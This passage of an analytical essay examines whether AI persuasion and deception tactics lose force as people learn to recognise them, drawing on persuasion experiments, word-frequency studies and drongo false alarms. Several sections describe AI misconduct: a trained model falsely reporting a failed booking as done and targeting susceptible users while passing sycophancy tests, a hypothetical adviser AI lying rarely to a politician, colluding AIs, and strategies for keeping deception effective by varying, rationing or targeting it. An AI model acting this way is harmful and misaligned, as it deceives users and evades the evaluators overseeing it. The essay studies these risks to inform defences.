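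The most pessimistic result is also the least reliable. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Can Humans Tell?*, 2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news passages on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human-written. Average ratings of the human-written and machine-written passages did not differ significantly. But about 98 per cent of the passages were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference.

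The published numbers are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged at least five passages, which would give more than 5,000 judgments. Their study therefore adds little to the evidence that untrained readers do badly. All four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so text from newer models may be easier or harder to recognise.

### What happened to "delve"

Scientific papers record how writers respond when a sign of AI writing becomes widely known. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that had recently become much more common in scientific English and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific writing. People began to remark on this publicly in spring 2024; *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites social media posts from 30 March and 1 April.

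The words best known as signs of AI writing then became less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) counted words in paper abstracts month by month and found that several of these words began to decline in April 2024. It also cites a later study that found a decline in "delve". "Significant", which fewer people associated with AI, kept becoming more common.

The fall came soon after the publicity. New versions of chatbots are an unlikely cause, because their effect on papers would have taken longer to appear. Authors may have started deleting words that could reveal their use of chatbots, or telling the chatbots to avoid those words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the AI-associated words it counted in full papers. It suggests that authors keep "underscore" because it sounds normal in a paper,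 but are more likely to replace "delve".

These counts measure how often writers use a word, not how readers react to it. Authors may have dropped "delve" because they feared suspicion, whether or not many readers were suspicious. In an experiment by Juzek and Ward, readers seemed wary of an abstract with "delve" in its first sentence, but the researchers describe the results as inconclusive. Some honest writers were probably harmed, because a scientist who had used the word for twenty years now had to avoid it or risk an accusation.

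"Delve" is also unusually easy to give up, because the word doesn't make an argument more convincing. A developer that removes flattery from a chatbot, by contrast, may see approval fall in its own ratings. The rapid decline of "delve" is therefore weak evidence that an effective exploit would disappear as quickly once people knew about it.

### Recognising AI and resisting it

People can know that an AI wrote a text and still find it persuasive, so researchers have to measure resistance separately, by testing whether the text changes what people believe or do.

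*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

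The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess, but they did little to disguise the AI. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, participants found it more human-like, but it became less persuasive and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

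That does not mean seeming artificial helps. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them, and groups of persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. A long series of different claims also lacks the fixed form that makes a stock sales line easy to recognise. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

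Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether people might come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, which would limit AI persuasion. They call the evidence for this weak, citing research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People who see a label already know what they would otherwise have to infer from style, so getting better at detecting AI writing may not protect them much. But a label shows only that AI wrote the message, not that a particular compliment is insincere or a particular statistic is false.

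For *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided 602 people into ten groups. Everyone read ten AI-written messages, five that supported their existing view and five that opposed it. Eight groups each read messages that used one deceptive strategy, such as fabricated evidence or a false appeal to authority. A ninth read messages that combined three strategies, and a control group read only factual arguments.

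Messages with fabricated or selective evidence moved people in the intended direction 69.7 per cent of the time when the message opposed their view, and 35.2 per cent of the time when it supported their view. People who already agree have less room to move, so the comparison with the control group is more informative than the difference between these two rates. These messages changed opinions significantly more than factual arguments did when they opposed people's existing views.

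Yeo and colleagues also had ten people think aloud while reading. One said that a statistic was "too absurdly high" but thought the situation could be possible without the numbers. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning sales of petrol cars, yet went from opposing a ban to being neutral. Both found the wider story plausible despite doubting a detail, which shows that distrust and persuasion can go together, though ten interviews are too few to show how common this is.

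The earlier formula for recognition, q(0) × (1 − k × r × m), shows why this matters. Suppose 90 per cent of users know that chatbots flatter (k) and recognise it 80 per cent of the time (r). If they resist only 10 per cent of the flattery they recognise (m), the flattery loses 7 per cent of its original potency. If they resist 70 per cent, it loses half. A survey that asks only whether people have noticed the flattery would produce the same results in both cases.

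Knowledge of the subject may protect people more than knowledge of AI. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about a topic changed their minds less when a message opposed their view. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

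### Meeting the same tactic again and again

None of these studies measured whether a persuasive tactic loses its effect on the same people over weeks or months of use. The Czech experiment followed people through repeated trials, but it measured recognition, and only within a single session.

Many participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies had several conversations, each on a different policy within a given study. The researchers adjusted their analysis for the number of earlier conversations and found that the AI's advantage was already present in people's first session. However, they designed the experiments to compare AI with human persuaders and did not vary how often people encountered the AI's methods.

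In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of these participants again, typically about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This decline does not show whether a second conversation would work less well than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The effect might also shrink if people learn what to expect.

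Yeo and colleagues' experiment could provide a small test of this. Each participant in the single-strategy groups read ten messages that used the same strategy, with the topics in random order. If the tenth message persuaded people less than the first, they might be adapting to the strategy, though they might also be tired after 15 minutes of reading. The study's main statistical model includes the strategy and several personal traits but not a message's place in the sequence.

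A longer experiment could use the design suggested in the first section, giving one group a chatbot that rarely flatters and another group one that usually does. After three months, researchers would show everyone new flattering answers and record who recognised the flattery and, separately, whose decisions it changed. If heavy exposure helped people recognise flattery but not resist it, a developer might receive more complaints while its approval ratings stayed high, and users would still make worse decisions.

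## Whether new, varied or rarely used tactics escape the cost

A sender whose tactic has lost effectiveness through overuse can try another. A hotel site could replace "Only 2 rooms left" with "Almost sold out", and a chatbot might agree with its users' opinions instead of complimenting them. How much effectiveness the sender regains depends on how broadly people generalize what they learned from the old tactic.

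### How far recognition spreads

A traveller who has realised that the hotel line was false may later recognise only that wording, or every claim of low stock, or every tactic that relies on false urgency.

| What she has learned to recognise | What she now doubts | What could still work on her |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | "Only 2 rooms left" | "Almost sold out" |
| One tactic | Any claim that stock is low | A countdown clock beside the price |
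| A family | Any pressure to decide quickly | Flattery or invented reviews |

People's recognition of a tactic may also carry over only partly to a new wording. In the earlier formula, q(0) × (1 − k × r × m), a new wording lowers r, the chance that someone who knows the tactic recognises it this time. With illustrative values of 60 per cent for q(0), 80 per cent for k and 50 per cent for m, potency is 38 per cent for a familiar wording with an r of 90 per cent, and 53 per cent for a new wording with an r of 30 per cent. Rewording therefore recovers about two-thirds of the lost potency in this example.

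Inoculation research offers some evidence on how much learning to recognize one tactic helps people recognize others. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes lessons about particular false claims from lessons about the techniques behind them. The designers of *ShieldUp!* (2025), a game about online scams, chose to teach techniques because they persist while individual scams change, and because spotting a technique in one setting should make it easier to spot in another.

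*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculated people also resisted arguments the lesson had not covered. But someone who has prepared to defend one belief may be on guard only about that belief, and might not notice the same technique elsewhere, such as in an advertisement for a pension.

Lessons about manipulation techniques can reach large audiences. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes a YouTube study with 22,632 participants, in which a short animation about common techniques made people better at recognising them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cautions that such lessons affect recognition most strongly, that recognition does not automatically lead to resistance, and that the effects seem to fade without repetition. In the formula's terms, the lessons raise r for a while and may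 leave m unchanged.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested whether protection carries over from one topic to another, using language models in place of people. Warnings built from false claims about education sometimes protected a model against false claims about health as well as health warnings did, and off-topic warnings were not consistently less effective. The test measured how credible the models rated each claim, not how they then acted. The result also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to warn a judge about a policy's strategy.

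An experiment on people could separate the levels directly. Researchers would teach one group to recognise a single low-stock message, then show everyone a reworded version, a countdown clock, a flattering review and a genuine deadline. If the lesson made the clock less persuasive but not the review, people would have learned to recognise the family of scarcity tactics. If it also made the genuine deadline less persuasive, the lesson would have led them to discount true information as well.

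### How many tactics work at once

The level of recognition determines how many working tactics a sender has. Call a tactic *live* from the day the sender discovers it until receivers recognise it well enough that it stops paying. Over a long period,

average number of live tactics = discovery rate × average lifetime

The average number of live tactics equals the rate at which a sender finds new ones multiplied by their average lifetime, however much individual lifetimes vary (Little's law in queueing theory). For example, a sender who finds one new tactic every 30 days, each lasting 90 days, has three live tactics on average.

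Now suppose that tactics come in families of ten and that recognising one exposes the rest. Only one discovery in ten starts a new family, so a new family appears every 300 days. If each family works for 90 days, the sender has an average of 0.3 working families at any time, and so has no working tactic for most of the year.

A sender who finds tactics ten times as fast would be back to three live families. Whether AI will always have a new tactic or people will catch on therefore depends on how fast the sender discovers tactics relative to how broadly people recognize them. Faster discovery helps the sender as much as broader recognition hurts, at least until the sender runs out of families.

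Using each tactic less often makes it last longer, but may not increase the total amount of deception. Suppose people recognise a tactic after 9,000 uses, and a new tactic is introduced every 30 days. At 100 uses a day, each tactic lasts 90 days, so three are in use at once, for a total of 300 uses a day. At 50 uses a day, each tactic lasts 180 days and six are in use at once, but the total is still 300.

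Rare use helps the sender more if recognition depends on something other than the total number of past uses. People may forget a tactic they seldom meet, and the operators of a filter may never notice complaints that arrive slowly. The foresighted optimiser that cut flattery from 45 to 27 per cent of its answers gained because its raters responded to that share.

### The drongo's false alarms

The best evidence that varying a deception keeps it effective comes from the fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa. Drongos follow pied babblers, meerkats and other animals, and warn them of approaching predators. When one of these animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take what the animal drops as it flees. Theft supplies 23 per cent of the drongo's food by weight.

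Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, watched 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari for 847.5 hours. Drongos in this population use 51 types of call in false alarms, 45 of which imitate other species. Each bird has between 9 and 32 types.

To find out what this variety achieves, the researchers gave 22 babblers food and played each bird four sets of three alarm calls, with 20 minutes between calls and three days between sets. In two sets, all three calls were the same type, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's. In the other two, the third call was the other type. The researchers timed how long each babbler took to resume feeding.

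The babblers responded for less time to the third call if it was the same as the first two, but for about as long as before if it was different, whichever call came first. Changing the call was therefore enough to prevent the decline, even when the change was to the drongo's own call, which was less alarming. In a separate test with 20 babblers, imitations of starling and babbler alarms kept the birds from feeding for longer than the drongo's own call did.

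Wild drongos appeared to make use of this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and more often after a failure. After a failure, a drongo that changed its call was more likely to get the food than one that repeated it, but this comparison rests on 60 attempts and only just reaches statistical significance. The drongos also chose when to switch, so another difference between the attempts could explain part of the higher success rate.

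In the playback experiment, repeated calls lost their effect on individual birds in the short term, but the experiment did not vary how common false alarms were across the population. It also shows that recognition can be narrow, since a babbler that had begun to ignore one false alarm still fell for a different one.

Narrow recognition may be the best a babbler can do. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* points out that babblers are safer from predators because they respond to drongos, and so must put up with some false alarms. An example with chosen numbers shows why treating all alarms as one family would not help. Suppose a babbler hears 80 true alarms, eight of each of ten types, and a drongo adds 20 false ones:

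- If the drongo gives all its false alarms with one type of call, 20 of the 28 alarms of that type are false, or 71 per cent. A babbler that ignores any type that is usually false will ignore this one.
- If the drongo spreads them evenly, 2 of every 10 alarms of each type are false. The babbler should heed them all.

A babbler that grouped all the types together would find 20 per cent false in both cases and would keep fleeing. Recognising a family protects receivers only where most of its members are false. People can safely dismiss every stranger who offers them an inheritance, but not every message that asks them to hurry, because many such messages are genuine.

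Other animals distrust the sender, so changing the call doesn't help a deceiver. Siberian jays sometimes intrude on neighbouring groups and give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played warning calls to breeding jays, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. Similarly, a company whose chatbot loses its users' trust will find them suspicious of every later tactic, provided they know whose model they are talking to.

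Receivers can also be suspicious of a situation. Capuchin monkeys frequently ignore alarm calls given during contests over food, according to *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*. The paper considers whether the monkeys hear a difference in the calls or take the circumstances into account.

Flower and colleagues accept that babblers may eventually stop responding to any of a drongo's calls, and that species that can recognise individual drongos could judge them by reputation.

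A drongo can do all this without understanding what a babbler believes. In Yong (2014), *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies*, the animal-intelligence researcher Nathan Emery suggests a simple rule of repeating whatever worked and changing whatever failed. The rule needs quick feedback, which a drongo gets by seeing at once whether the babbler drops its food. A policy trained against a fixed evaluator also gets quick feedback, but a trick that works on that evaluator keeps working, so a policy following this rule would never change it.

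### Tactics aimed at a few people

A sender can also keep a tactic rare by using it only on the people most likely to fall for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations with the latest version and trained it again.

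In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it in users who would reward that response.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of these users susceptible, with background text implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The text for the other users implied that they were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training.

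The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. Both had limited success, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Averages can conceal this kind of behaviour. Suppose a model manipulates 90 per cent of its susceptible users and 1 per cent of the rest. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, only about 2.8 per cent of all conversations contain manipulation. A tester who sampled conversations at random would see an occasional fault, and would have to compare groups of users to discover that it affects most of the susceptible ones.

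There would also be fewer complaints. At the previous section's rate of one post a week per million users, a habit that reached only 2 per cent of 500 million people would produce 10 posts a week instead of 500. The people affected might also like the answers they received and learn of the harm much later, so they would have little feedback and little reason to resist. A targeted tactic could therefore become nearly universal among the people it works on and still keep most of its effect.

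The experiment could not test that last step, because its simulated users never learned. It also placed clues to susceptibility in the text, and real users may not reveal theirs so clearly. But users who return every day reveal much more about themselves than a single paragraph could.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows a user's values and weaknesses can tailor its arguments to that person, whereas advertising and propaganda have to appeal to many people. Two users who compared the arguments they received might then find no wording in common, although both could still recognise a family of tactics such as flattery.

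*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies real people rather than simulated users. Participants in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health, with real stakes. The study measures how often the model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. These measures are close to prevalence and potency, so repeating them as people gain experience with AI would help to trace q(p).

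### Whether people would adapt

*Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay about AI risks, argues that people who predict mass manipulation wrongly assume that society won't adapt. Its author recalls expecting in early 2020 that Western countries would barely respond to COVID, but they responded aggressively. The essay predicts that if AI can make a convincing case for any claim, true or false, people will adapt by no longer treating a convincing case as evidence.

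The same reasoning applies to the notice that every hotel displays, which gives a traveller no information. According to the essay, people will probably rely on their own experience, experts they trust and their friends, as they mostly do already.

It also describes a way that many clumsy senders could spoil a tactic for a skilled one. Suppose anyone could make language models recommend things by planting text online for them to learn from. Companies would do it to sell their products, and campaigners to promote their causes. Developers would then have to stop it, or customers would learn to distrust the models' recommendations. By the time a hostile government tried the same method, people would already have adapted. This prevalence cost applies to the whole family of tactics, so it would affect the government's message even if that message resembled no advertisement.

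The essay's historical example is less useful. According to the essay, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did not swing a US presidential election, partly because many other groups used similar tactics and partly because the tactics did not work very well. If they never worked well, their failure is not evidence for or against wear-out.

Even if people adapt, they may become warier without getting better at telling what is real. The essay acknowledges that this would be harmful, and that people might stop believing witnesses' phone videos. It also offers little support for the step from knowing about a tactic to resisting it, which the research on AI labels gives reason to doubt.

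A reader's reply to the essay objects that many people are unaware of what AI can do. The reader recalls a streamer who praised the writing in an AI-generated quiz, and only one other viewer seemed to notice that AI had written it. The reader also mentions Reddit posts that keep their high scores after the top comments identify them as AI-written. If the reader is right, most of the streamer's audience did not recognise the AI, whereas the Reddit users recognised it and rewarded the posts anyway. These are one person's impressions, but they fit the distinction between r and m.

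When awareness is uneven, a tactic can also lose most of its average effectiveness while still working as well as before on some people. If 90 per cent of people become immune to a tactic that used to succeed 60 per cent of the time, its overall success rate falls to 6 per cent, but it remains 60 per cent among everyone else. Senders who can identify the people who are still susceptible and target them lose very little.

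The essay grants that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, held by few people and very sudden. Each of these would undermine a condition for tactics to wear out. Secrecy keeps k, the share of people who know the tactic, close to zero. If only one group has the capability, there are no clumsy imitators to expose it. A sudden advance gives people too little time to learn.

The author expects such a situation to end quickly, because anyone who used the capability aggressively would draw attention to it. That may be right, but a sender who wants to win one vote or gain control of one company needs to succeed only once. In the illustration where a family of tactics is effective for 90 days in every 300, a sender who can choose the date can act within those 90 days. Recognizing the tactic the following month protects other people but does not reverse the vote.

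The essay also predicts that competing AI systems will expose each other's tricks and win trust by offering credible evidence, but competition does not always have this effect. Hotel sites that competed for the same travellers copied each other's scarcity messages, and a site that denounced these messages would have cast doubt on its own. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) links competition for audiences to misaligned behaviour in language models.

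### A lie from a trusted adviser

According to the essay, the blogger Dynomight thinks that AI could become extremely persuasive by entering the social circles that people rely on when they distrust arguments. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises a related concern through a hypothetical politician whose AI has given her excellent advice for years and now reports that a long-serving human adviser is working against her. The report looks like the AI's earlier good advice, and her staff and the think tanks she reads seem to confirm it because they use the same AI.

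An AI adviser's one lie to a politician, among thousands of true statements, meets almost none of the conditions under which a tactic wears out. A single lie gives her no pattern to recognise. She may never learn that it was false, because the AI also selects what she reads. She has little motive to resist, since trusting the AI has served her well and rivals who check everything will move more slowly. The only condition in her favour is that she deals with the same adviser for years, so she could learn from its lies if she ever discovered them.

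The predator's calculation shows why a person might sensibly keep trusting a deceptive adviser. For illustration, suppose each piece of good advice is worth 1 to her, each lie loses her 100, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. She gains about 0.9 per statement on average by following all the advice, and should stop only if more than about 1 per cent of statements are lies. The adviser therefore has a reason to lie rarely. Rarity protects it, but did not protect the sender whose tactics lost their effectiveness after 9,000 uses.

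But she also has the most reason to check the decisions that give the adviser the best opportunities to lie. If a lie about whom to dismiss would lose her 10,000, following such advice without checking loses her about 9 on average, even if only one piece of it in 1,000 is a lie. She could accept routine advice but investigate independently before dismissing anyone, much as a bird tastes a doubtful insect before swallowing it.

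That defence depends on finding evidence the AI has not shaped. The article deliberately focuses on a pessimistic case, in which different AIs may collude and nobody has put safeguards in place. Its proposed safeguards include preventing copies of one AI from sharing large stores of memory and giving rival AIs the job of catching each other's lies. According to the article, true information alone probably would not correct the politician, because people often keep false beliefs even when others try hard to change them.

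### Whether anyone can optimise persuasion

Some people doubt that AI will become much more persuasive, because developers have no easy way to measure success. A program that can check a maths answer thousands of times an hour cannot check whether an argument changed a reader's mind. Views and shares only measure attention, and a post can spread widely among people who already agree with it.

The objection is stronger for lasting belief than for immediate approval. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 39,000 users for each version of an answer to detect a rise in approval from 50 to 51 per cent, which is easy if its chatbot has 500 million weekly users. Donations are also easy to count. Finding out what people still believe months later takes much longer. Training on immediate reactions might therefore produce a model that is very good at getting people to agree,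 but only temporarily.

Tactics also last longer when their effects are hard to measure. If the sender cannot easily tell whether a tactic worked, the people it fooled probably cannot either, so they will be slow to learn from it. Suppose poor feedback makes discovery ten times slower, with one new tactic every 300 days, but each tactic lasts 900 days. The sender still has three working tactics on average. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow progress than to expect few working tactics at any one time.

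### Parasites and redesigned messages

*Persona Parasitology* compares certain AI personas to parasites. Some users have posted text that brings out the same chatbot persona in other people's conversations, often with talk of spirals and awakening. The essay argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it harms the people who pass it on.

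Parasites vary, and those that evade their hosts' defences leave more copies. If developers suppress these personas, the essay predicts that subtler versions will appear within months. It also predicts that the patterns will specialise. Those that depend on a long relationship with one user should become milder, because a user in crisis may stop using the chatbot. Those that spread through public posts or training data can do more harm and still spread, because they no longer need the user once the text is online.

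Selection of this kind can be slow. If one copy in 1,000 has a variation that people don't yet recognise, and that variation spreads 20 per cent faster per generation than the others, it will take about 38 generations to make up half of all copies. That is roughly nine months if a generation lasts a week.

An AI with a good model of its audience could work out why a message has stopped working and write a better one the same afternoon. The essay lists this as a way the comparison may fail. Deliberate redesign would raise the discovery rate, perhaps enormously. But if the AI is poor at predicting what will persuade people, it would still have to try many versions and keep the ones that spread. Selection also works on patterns that nobody designed to deceive, so a check for harmful intent would miss some of them.

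How much either process gains depends on what people have learned to recognise. Someone who watches for spirals will miss the same pattern when the topic is productivity. But a pattern that spreads through people has to get them to pass it on, just as an advance-fee fraudster has to ask for money. A user who becomes suspicious whenever a chatbot urges her to post its words elsewhere is watching for a feature that a new version cannot easily drop, though she will also turn down a few harmless requests.
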